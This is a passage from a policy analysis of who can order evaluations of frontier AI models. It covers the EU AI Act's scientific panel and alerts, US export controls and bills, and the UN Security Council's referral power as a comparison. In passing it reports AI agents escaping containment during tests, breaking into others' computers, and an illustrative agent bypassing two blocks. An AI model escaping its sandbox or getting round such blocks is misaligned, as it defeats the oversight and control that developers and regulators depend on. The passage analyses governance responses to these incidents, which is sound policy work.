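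Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, points out in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best people in the field often have some ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of flaws. Zenner thinks this is tolerable as long as enough panel members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial.

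A panel without any such people could hardly judge a frontier model. But Zenner's condition works better for advice than for alerts. A group writing a report only needs to be impartial on average, whereas an alert needs 31 of 60 votes and can fail because of one or two members who stand to lose from it.

### Does the AI Office control its own referrer?

The panel depends much more on the Commission than on industry. The Commission chooses the members and decides every two years whether to renew them. It also appoints the chair and vice-chair, though on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly supply the secretariat. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt rules of procedure, including voting rules. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence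 rules.

The AI Office also has some influence through fees, because experts earn them only for tasks it has requested. A member who drafts an alert on their own initiative is not paid for the work and must then persuade 30 colleagues to read it.

At least one person appears to have a role in both the AI Office and the panel. When the AI Office began enforcing the Act in August 2026, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. One member in sixty can rarely change the outcome of a vote, and communication between the two bodies is useful. But an adviser to the office who also sat on the panel would be in an awkward position if the panel wanted to issue an alert that the office did not want.

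The AI Office still has no vote, and the regulation gives it no right to stop an alert that 31 members are determined to issue. The office controls the panel's resources and what happens after an alert, but not the members' judgement. Most of the scientists on the panel have careers elsewhere and little need of the Commission's fees.

There is also a reasonable case for keeping the panel this close to the Commission. The panel's members are unelected, and if they could order evaluations directly, they would commit public staff and open up companies' secrets without answering to anyone for the results. The Commission answers to the European Parliament and the courts. Its staff are also scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people, and a few weak alerts could occupy a good part of it. Screening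 alerts also protects developers from hostile use of them. The AI Office, unlike Tarn, has no commercial interest in leaving Tarn's agent untested, and a new regulator that wants to prove itself might welcome an alert.

These are good arguments for letting the AI Office make the final decision, but not for letting it close an alert without giving reasons. The arrangement works well when the office is overworked or has missed something, because an alert brings the problem to its attention. But an independent referrer would be most valuable when the Commission knows about a problem and would rather leave it alone, for example to avoid a trade dispute, and in that case the arrangement works badly.

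### National quotas

Governments also have some influence over the panel's membership. The panel regulation needed the member states' approval, and according to Zenner they used this to press the Commission for national quotas. Each member state gets one to three experts, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are in the European Economic Area but not the EU. Together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members.

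Zenner doubts that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus can each supply an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models. Zenner also thinks earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who were close to public policy and far from the technology. A country is guaranteed a seat only if it has a qualified applicant and the panel as a whole covers the necessary expertise. Zenner urged the Commission to use this exception and to look for independent evaluators and for researchers in their twenties and thirties.

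The European Commission's published list includes at least one expert from each of the 27 member states. Forty-nine members come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum. The other eleven include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most members work in universities, and others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The quotas limited how many outsiders could join, but did not keep out well-known ones. The list of names does not show whether the weakest appointees are good enough, which matters because the panel cannot reach its threshold of 31 with its most prominent members alone.

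Quotas do, however, limit each government's influence over alerts, an advantage Zenner does not discuss. Members sit in a personal capacity, but if a government pressured its nationals anyway, it could sway at most three votes. Seven countries have the full three members, and even together those members would have 21 votes, ten short of what an alert requires.

### A year of alerts without a panel

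The Commission planned to use alerts well before anyone was in place to issue them. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August to monitor general-purpose models. The Commission's own investigative powers would not begin until a year later, and it hoped the interim arrangement would encourage companies to sign a voluntary code of practice.

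The panel could not have been in place in August 2025, because the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications only in June, with a deadline of 14 September. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could issue an alert during ten of the twelve months that alerts were supposed to cover.

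Nothing suggests that the Commission delayed on purpose, and it had hundreds of applications and national quotas to work through. But an authority that appoints the people who refer systems to it can leave the referral power unused by appointing them slowly. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline for the appointments, or by letting a temporary panel start work in the meantime.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators recognise signs of models evading human oversight. Such contractors can help the Commission notice problems itself, but they have no right to issue an alert.

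### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after the two companies had disclosed their break-ins. The Commission began by questioning companies across the industry. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received requests about security, and about twenty had received them about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

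The security questions covered how companies protect their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them once they are on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that they included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. With the requests, the Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. It was therefore checking how developers arrange their own evaluations before deciding whether to order any itself.

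On 9 October, Virkkunen met the panel for a special session on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions to a more specific set of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

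Accounts of the dates differ. In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen dates the general requests to August and the specific ones to 6 November, whereas Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked about the break-ins in October. Constantin also relays an October report that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient. Most likely, there were at least two rounds of requests, and the accounts refer to different letters.

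Both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If so, the power to demand information is limited, because a developer cannot hand over records of something it never noticed.

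Formal proceedings were expected by January, but on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the Commission as studying the companies' answers.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert about any model. The Commission's account of the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, does not mention one. According to that account, the panel was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Press reports on the planned proceedings do not mention an alert either.

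This is good evidence but not proof. The panel could in principle have issued an alert that the AI Office closed two weeks later, and the public might not know. The panel regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but this requirement does not expressly cover alerts. Members must also keep confidential information to themselves.

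The simplest explanation for the panel's silence is that the Commission would have learned nothing new from an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed it, and the commissioner had called the panel in to discuss the incidents. Members who can put their questions into an official request have little reason to gather 31 votes for an alert.

An alert might have sped things up a little. If the panel had adopted one on 9 October and the AI Office had needed no further information, the office would have had to decide by 23 October, two weeks before the specific questions went out, according to Virkkunen's dates. But sending those questions would have satisfied the duty to decide, so the companies would still have received much the same letter. The case therefore shows that the panel can be useful as an adviser, but its role as a referrer has yet to be tested. That would take a danger that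 the AI Office had overlooked or did not want to pursue.

### Models that are still in testing

The proceedings may depend on whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Commission has two possible answers.

One is the official's reply that a model comes under the rules once it gets out and affects the EU market. A court may not accept this, because the model escaped and broke into somebody else's computers, and nobody placed it on the market. The reply still has some intuitive appeal, since a test that reaches other people's computers is no longer just a test.

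The other answer, which people familiar with the case gave Bloomberg, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view the breach lies in the company's precautions, and the model's legal status matters less. The Act gives this some support, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks arising from a model's development. However, Commissioner Virkkunen said in a Dublin speech, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), that the duty applies to all advanced models placed on the European market. An unreleased model has not been placed on that market, although its developer may well sell others there.

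The facts could also differ between the two OpenAI models involved. Stan reports that one was the company's flagship, Sol. An exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to Sol if a version of it was already on sale in the EU at the time.

The dispute affects the panel because it can issue alerts only about general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market. If the courts read this strictly, the panel could not validly issue an alert about a developer's strongest internal model until the developer released it. Tarn's agent, an early version of which the water company was using, would fall between an internal model and a released one. A legislature copying the European design could avoid the problem by allowing alerts about any model a developer has trained, whether or not it is on the market.

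### Pressure from Washington

Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could also increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump already accuses the EU of targeting American firms and has made American dominance in AI a central part of policy.

The Commission has taken some care to look even-handed. Its first requests went to Chinese companies as well, and Virkkunen said in Dublin that the rules apply whether a developer is based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating. Even so, the two companies facing proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations at the October meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the worst incidents. But if they are facing proceedings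 mainly because they published the most, other developers will conclude that they should publish less.

A qualified alert could help the Commission, because an investigation that 31 scientists requested, with reasons, is easier to defend than one the Commission started by itself. This defence would not persuade everyone, since at least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area.

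The Commission's discretion also makes it vulnerable to pressure. It decides whether to pursue American developers, and it also negotiates trade with the American government on behalf of the whole EU. There is no public evidence that such pressure has delayed the case against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission seems to be preparing to go ahead. But if the decision slips into January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether legal doubt, a staff shortage or American pressure caused the delay.

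## Conflicts of interest when a government decides what is evaluated

The European Commission has a conflict of interest because it supervises American developers and also negotiates trade with their government. Any referrer powerful enough to be effective will probably have one too, because developers can refuse a test unless someone can compel it. The bodies that can are mostly governments, and the most important of these governments also host the developers, buy from them or promote them abroad.

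A conflict of interest is an interest that could lead a body away from its mandate, whether or not it does. The argument is therefore that governments will have reasons to evaluate the wrong systems, not that they will do so.

### Does an evaluation need compulsion?

Many evaluations are voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release. Developers have reasons to agree, since government testers know about threats that a company cannot easily study alone, and a company that refuses may look as if it has something to hide.

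Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on developers' consent to examine their models since the government founded it in 2023. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and no statute entitles it to see a model, so it could not require access when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1.

It still has conflicts of interest, even though it can't compel evaluations. In 2025 the department that houses it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their models in public services. A government that gives up the power to compel evaluations can therefore end up with a weak evaluator that still has a conflict of interest.

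Relying on developers to consent to evaluation works when they expect to do well or value the testers' help. It fails when an evaluation matters most, which is when a developer has found something worrying and would rather not disclose it.

But the referrer doesn't need to hold the power itself. A legislature could let a panel of scientists with no power over anyone make referrals, and oblige a government agency to act on them. The agency would still have a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose whether to evaluate. The EU has an independent panel but no obligation to act on its referrals. A conflict can do harm only where somebody has discretion, so the risk depends on how much discretion a law leaves to the conflicted body, and at which step.

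### Which governments have a stake?

The United States has all three kinds of stake. It hosts most of the leading developers. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and a driver of the stock market. The government also buys AI and can have disputes with its suppliers. In February 2026, it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon.

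The US government's promotion of the industry extends to single companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did so. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry has not reported any findings. It is relevant to evaluations because the Commerce Department also houses CAISI, and every major bill on frontier AI would give the department more power.

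The EU is a partial exception. It can compel access to a model, and it has no leading American developer to protect. But its trade interests could make it too lenient, and its critics suspect it of being too harsh on foreign firms. Illinois may be a better exception. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the state's SB 315 requires audits, starting in January 2028, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must also publish summaries. None of the biggest American developers has its headquarters in Illinois, but all of them want to do business there. A jurisdiction with a large market and no large developers has some power to compel developers and less reason to be lenient with them.

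A state, though, has no classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers, and Congress can override its laws. The federal government is hard to replace for the most dangerous models, so its record in 2026 matters.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, and this one did not try to. It does not require a licence or clearance, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump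 Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Each developer therefore decides whether to take part in the review the president created.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from the former adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Trump feared the earlier draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. This is fairly direct evidence that the government's interest in promoting AI affected its plans for evaluating it. The effect was limited, because the delay lasted twelve days and the final order kept many features of the draft.

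A developer has nothing to appeal under a voluntary scheme, and the public cannot check how the scheme works because the administration has not published the framework. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the White House shared a draft with developers in July and asked for comments. It makes sense to consult the people who know the models best, but Hatheway had warned in May, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), that a review designed together with the companies under review would not be independent. Because the framework and its drafts are unpublished, the public cannot tell how much the companies changed.

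### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that left everything to developers, the administration forced two of the most advanced American models off the market. On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had just released. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

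The letter had much the same effect as an order for an evaluation, because Anthropic could get its products back only by satisfying the government that they were safe enough. On 26 June, after two weeks of intensive talks, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls altogether four days later, citing an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls. The controls had lasted 18 days.

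The Commerce Department imposed the controls and also judged whether they were still needed, and hardly anyone outside it could review its decisions. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had few claims to bring in court other than constitutional ones.

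The simplest conflict of interest is a government going easy on its own industry, but here Commerce was willing to hurt a leading American company when it saw a security risk. The administration had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. It could have sent the June letter out of real fear about the safeguards, a grudge, or some of each, and no public evidence settles which. The speed of the reversal doesn't settle it either, because a company under that much pressure would move quickly whether it was fixing a real fault or giving in to an unfair demand. A government with a conflict of interest can be too harsh as well as too lenient, and a safeguard that only forces it to act would not address the harshness.

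### A testing centre without powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest American equivalent to the British institute. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It makes no binding decisions, so there is nothing to appeal.

A Commerce Secretary can also easily reshape the centre, because Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. Hatheway reports industry sources' claim that the administration had "sidelined" it. According to Lau and colleagues, its director, Chris Fall, took part in the June talks with Anthropic and left in July after three months in the job. None of this proves interference, but a tester who reports to the department in charge of promoting American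 technology, and whose office that department could reorganise at any time, would need some courage to deliver bad news about an important model.

A draft House bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would still be small next to the spending of the companies it tests. The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same sponsors, defines a "very large" developer partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. The proposed budget is about 3% of that annual figure, and CAISI would have to cover several developers with it.

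A legal power to test would not make up for a lack of staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would be binding only as far as CAISI could keep up. A government that wanted to spare developers could leave such a law in force and cut the testing agency's budget.

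### The deadline for hiring auditors

Under the administration's latest step, the companies arrange the examination themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on dates. Each company is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each must also form an internal team for the same purpose. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards.

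Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, but its deadline rests on the companies' agreement, not on any of his legal powers. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing it. According to CNA's report of the White House statement, the only review is by a committee of each company's own board, and the companies "will aim" to convene these committees by the end of January.

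External auditors could still help. They may find problems that staff missed, and a company that ignored its auditor would be in a poor position after an accident. But each company chooses and pays its auditor, and the announced terms do not specify how much the auditor may see or whom it must tell. If Tarn had signed the accord, its auditor might have learned about the agent's two bypassed blocks from the company's logs, but the announced terms would not have required it to tell anyone outside Tarn, which already knew about them.

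### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would turn some of this into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None had passed by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has two versions, which differ enough to need separate rows.

| | Who triggers an evaluation | Who evaluates | Who can appeal |
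|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The law, at least every six months; Commerce can order extra assessments | Private assessor with a Commerce licence, hired by the developer | Developer, against an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revision | Adds audits where AI systems help to build new ones | Private assessors | No bill text by 26 November |
| MONITOR Act | The law, before any release of an advanced model | Private assessors | Presumably the developer, under general law |
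| SAFE AI Act draft | The law, before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Presumably the developer, under general law |

"General law" here means the ordinary American rule that a company can challenge an agency's final decision in federal court unless a statute provides otherwise.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It requires the largest developers to retain a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The assessor reviews the developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks, including risks from models that only the developer's own staff use. This is more an audit than an evaluation, though the assessor can demand access to systems as well as records. The Under Secretary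 for AI Security, an official at the Commerce Department, holds the referral power alone and can order an extra assessment at any time without a vote, for example after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding.

The water company's engineer could send Commerce a report, since the bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the Under Secretary "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The report would probably fail anyway, because the bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and Tarn's agent took 4 × 10^25. The Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it, so efficiently trained frontier models would remain below it.

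If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model with a provisional order that takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. No court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims.

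These rules would have improved on the June episode by giving Anthropic written reasons and a hearing, and Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the June controls lasted only 18 days. Under the bill, Commerce could impose a suspension of that length and lift it without issuing a final order, so no judge would review the evidence. The Secretary can also pick the hearing officer.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to punish a company through another law. An administration could still argue that an export control addresses a different danger, such as a foreign rival obtaining the technology. Commerce described its June decision in those terms, referring to "diversion risks".

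Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits, which would probably have blocked Illinois's law. The revision would override only weaker state laws, preserving authorities that can compel developers without answering to the White House. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The July rules on hearings and courts may therefore change.

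Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests they doubt that the present system is really voluntary. Because every new advanced model would need approval, Commerce could not exempt a favoured developer by failing to refer it. It could still approve a favoured developer's model on weak evidence or delay a disfavoured developer's model. Delay is the greater danger under a licensing system, because an official can block a release by doing nothing.

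Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is a Republican, have published the **SAFE AI Act** as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. The draft could have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, if the test that went wrong counted as a use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period the Secretary could halt models but would not have the evaluators whose findings are supposed to guide those decisions. The June episode involved a similar combination.

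Congress could give the power to another department. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast also describes, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce. Homeland Security is less involved than Commerce in selling American technology, so the change would reduce the conflict of interest within the department making the decision. It would not prevent pressure from the president, who oversees both departments.

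A judge would be a stronger check on unfair orders. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company has an obvious interest in that rule after what happened in June, but the rule also addresses a real problem. However, a court might need days to understand a danger that could spread in hours. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an advocacy group, would instead let the government act first in an emergency and give the courts a prompt chance to review the action. That seems the better compromise for a suspension that does serious damage within a week, provided the review happens within days, not the 45 days that could pass under the July bill.

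### Private assessors or a government agency

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private assessors, while the SAFE draft relies on government staff. Both aim for independent evaluators, but they differ on whom the evaluators most need to be independent from.

Supporters of private assessors point first to the state's lack of expertise. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match, and governments face the same competition for staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI changes faster than any law can, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would keep up better than fixed rules. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries already rely on independent auditors who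 see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Private assessors also have some distance from politics, because a Commerce Secretary can rename CAISI or replace its director but has no such power over a private firm.

The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Competition among assessors can then reward leniency, since developers may prefer a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five laboratories that would need assessing, so an assessor that offends one of them risks losing about a fifth of its market, whereas an accountant who loses a client has thousands of other potential clients. The institute suggests that the government might do the job faster and more independently.

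To address this, the July text requires assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to report where their money comes from. Commerce must revoke the licence of an assessor whose verified models turn out not to be safe enough, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This is hard to reconcile with Freedman's case for verifiers who are accountable for outcomes. Few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, which is a reason for the protection, but the protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main discipline on assessors.

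Commerce controls the licences through an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints. A private assessor would therefore depend on the government for its right to operate, as well as on the developer for its fees. If the administration wanted a particular model on the market, the assessor would have two reasons to find nothing wrong with it.

Supporters of a government evaluator can also point to knowledge that only a state has. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in biological and nuclear defence. The point is correct, even though OpenAI may prefer a single federal evaluator to a collection of state laws. An assessor who has never seen classified research on pathogens will struggle to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make one.

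The case for a government agency is strongest for weapons and advanced hacking, where the state has secret knowledge and few companies need testing. Private assessors are better suited to checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules, which requires many hours inside the company and little classified information. Their worst conflict of interest is that the developer chooses and pays them. This is fairly easy to reduce, because someone else could choose them and pay them from a levy on the industry. The July bill already makes large developers pay a registration fee. According to a July Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues, the administration has considered a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. That would make evaluators more independent of the Commerce Department, but less independent of the developers who fund the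 watchdog.

### When Commerce does nothing

The rights of appeal in the July bill protect much better against a government that is too harsh on developers than against one that is too lenient. Suppose an assessor finds that a model could help to build a biological weapon and refers it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must receive the referral "for consideration of an emergency order", but the bill sets no deadline for a decision and does not require reasons for a refusal. The developer could contest an order in court, but the bill gives the assessor and the people at risk no procedure for contesting the lack of one.

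State attorneys general provide a partial remedy. They can sign up to receive assessors' reports and referrals, so the Secretary could not easily hide a refusal. They can also sue a developer that breaks the assessment rules, though the federal Attorney General can take over by bringing a case on the same violations. But they cannot issue an emergency order, and the bill forbids federal officials other than the Secretary to restrict the model on the same grounds. The Secretary alone can therefore keep a dangerous model running by leaving a referral unanswered. Anthropic's draft has the same gap, because a judge could suspend a model only at Commerce's request.

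## Veto: the UN Security Council's power to refer cases

The United Nations Security Council also lets one government stop a referral. Five of its fifteen members have a veto, so any one of them can block a decision by voting against it.

The UN Security Council can refer suspected atrocities to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The Council has no special power over AI systems, but its members vote in public and usually explain their votes, so the records show in some detail how governments use a referral power when their own interests are at stake.

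### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces, gives each Security Council member one vote. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The other ten members serve for two years. Any seven of the fifteen members can also block a proposal by declining to support it.

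A permanent member that dislikes a proposal can also abstain, which lets it pass. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates a handbook on the subject, notes that a resolution passed in 2020 with only one permanent member voting for it and the other four abstaining.

Vetoes do not apply to procedural decisions, which need only nine votes, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains. Members have disagreed about which decisions are procedural. In 1959, when the Council had eleven members, it treated an inquiry into fighting in Laos as procedural and voted ten to one to send a subcommittee, over the Soviet Union's objection. The Council cannot treat a referral to the Court as procedural, because a referral must rest on Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows the Council to bind every state.

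The Charter also has a recusal rule, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. The rule applies mainly to decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Referrals fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on whether to refer its own conduct.

Even under Chapter VI the rule has had little effect. Sievers and Daws, in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, describe how Russia vetoed a draft resolution in March 2014 that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft's wording placed it under Chapter VI, yet no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the rule seven months later, in a general debate about how the Council works.

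### Three routes to the Court

The Council is only one of three referrers. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets out the routes in Article 13:

| Who starts the case | Who else must agree | Link to a member state needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A member state of the Court | Nobody | Yes |
| The Security Council | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | No |
| The Court's prosecutor | A panel of the Court's judges | Yes |

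Without a Security Council referral, the International Criminal Court can act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the suspect is a national of such a state. A Council referral removes this requirement. It is therefore the only way for the Court to reach crimes committed by a non-member's nationals on that non-member's own territory, unless that state consents.

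Under Article 15, the prosecutor may act on information from any reliable source, including private organisations, and must judge how serious it is. If there is a reasonable basis for an investigation, the prosecutor asks the judges to authorise one. If they refuse, the prosecutor can ask again with new facts. A prosecutor who decides not to proceed must tell the people who supplied the information. The EU's AI Office has no comparable duty when it closes an alert from its scientific panel.

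The war in Ukraine shows how much the choice of referral route matters. Russia would have vetoed any referral by the Security Council, but Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, and about forty of the Court's member states referred the situation in 2022. In March 2023 the judges issued a warrant for President Putin. Russia had no vote at any stage, but it has not handed him over, so a referral can avoid a permanent member's veto and still fail to bring a suspect to court.

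### Darfur, Libya and Syria

When the Council considered referring Sudan, Libya and Syria, none of them had joined the International Criminal Court or accepted its jurisdiction, so the Court could take up crimes by their own forces only if the Council referred them.

In January 2005 a UN commission of inquiry reported on atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, and recommended a referral. The Council took two months to agree on one. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), on 31 March eleven members voted in favour, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained.

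The United States objected to the Court trying nationals of countries that had never joined it, but said it had decided not to oppose the resolution partly because the text protected Americans. China did not want a referral without Sudan's consent. Algeria preferred a process run by the African Union. Brazil favoured referring Darfur but abstained because it thought the concessions in the text went too far. The concessions therefore lost the sponsors Brazil's vote, which they did not need, but helped them avoid a US veto, which would have blocked the referral.

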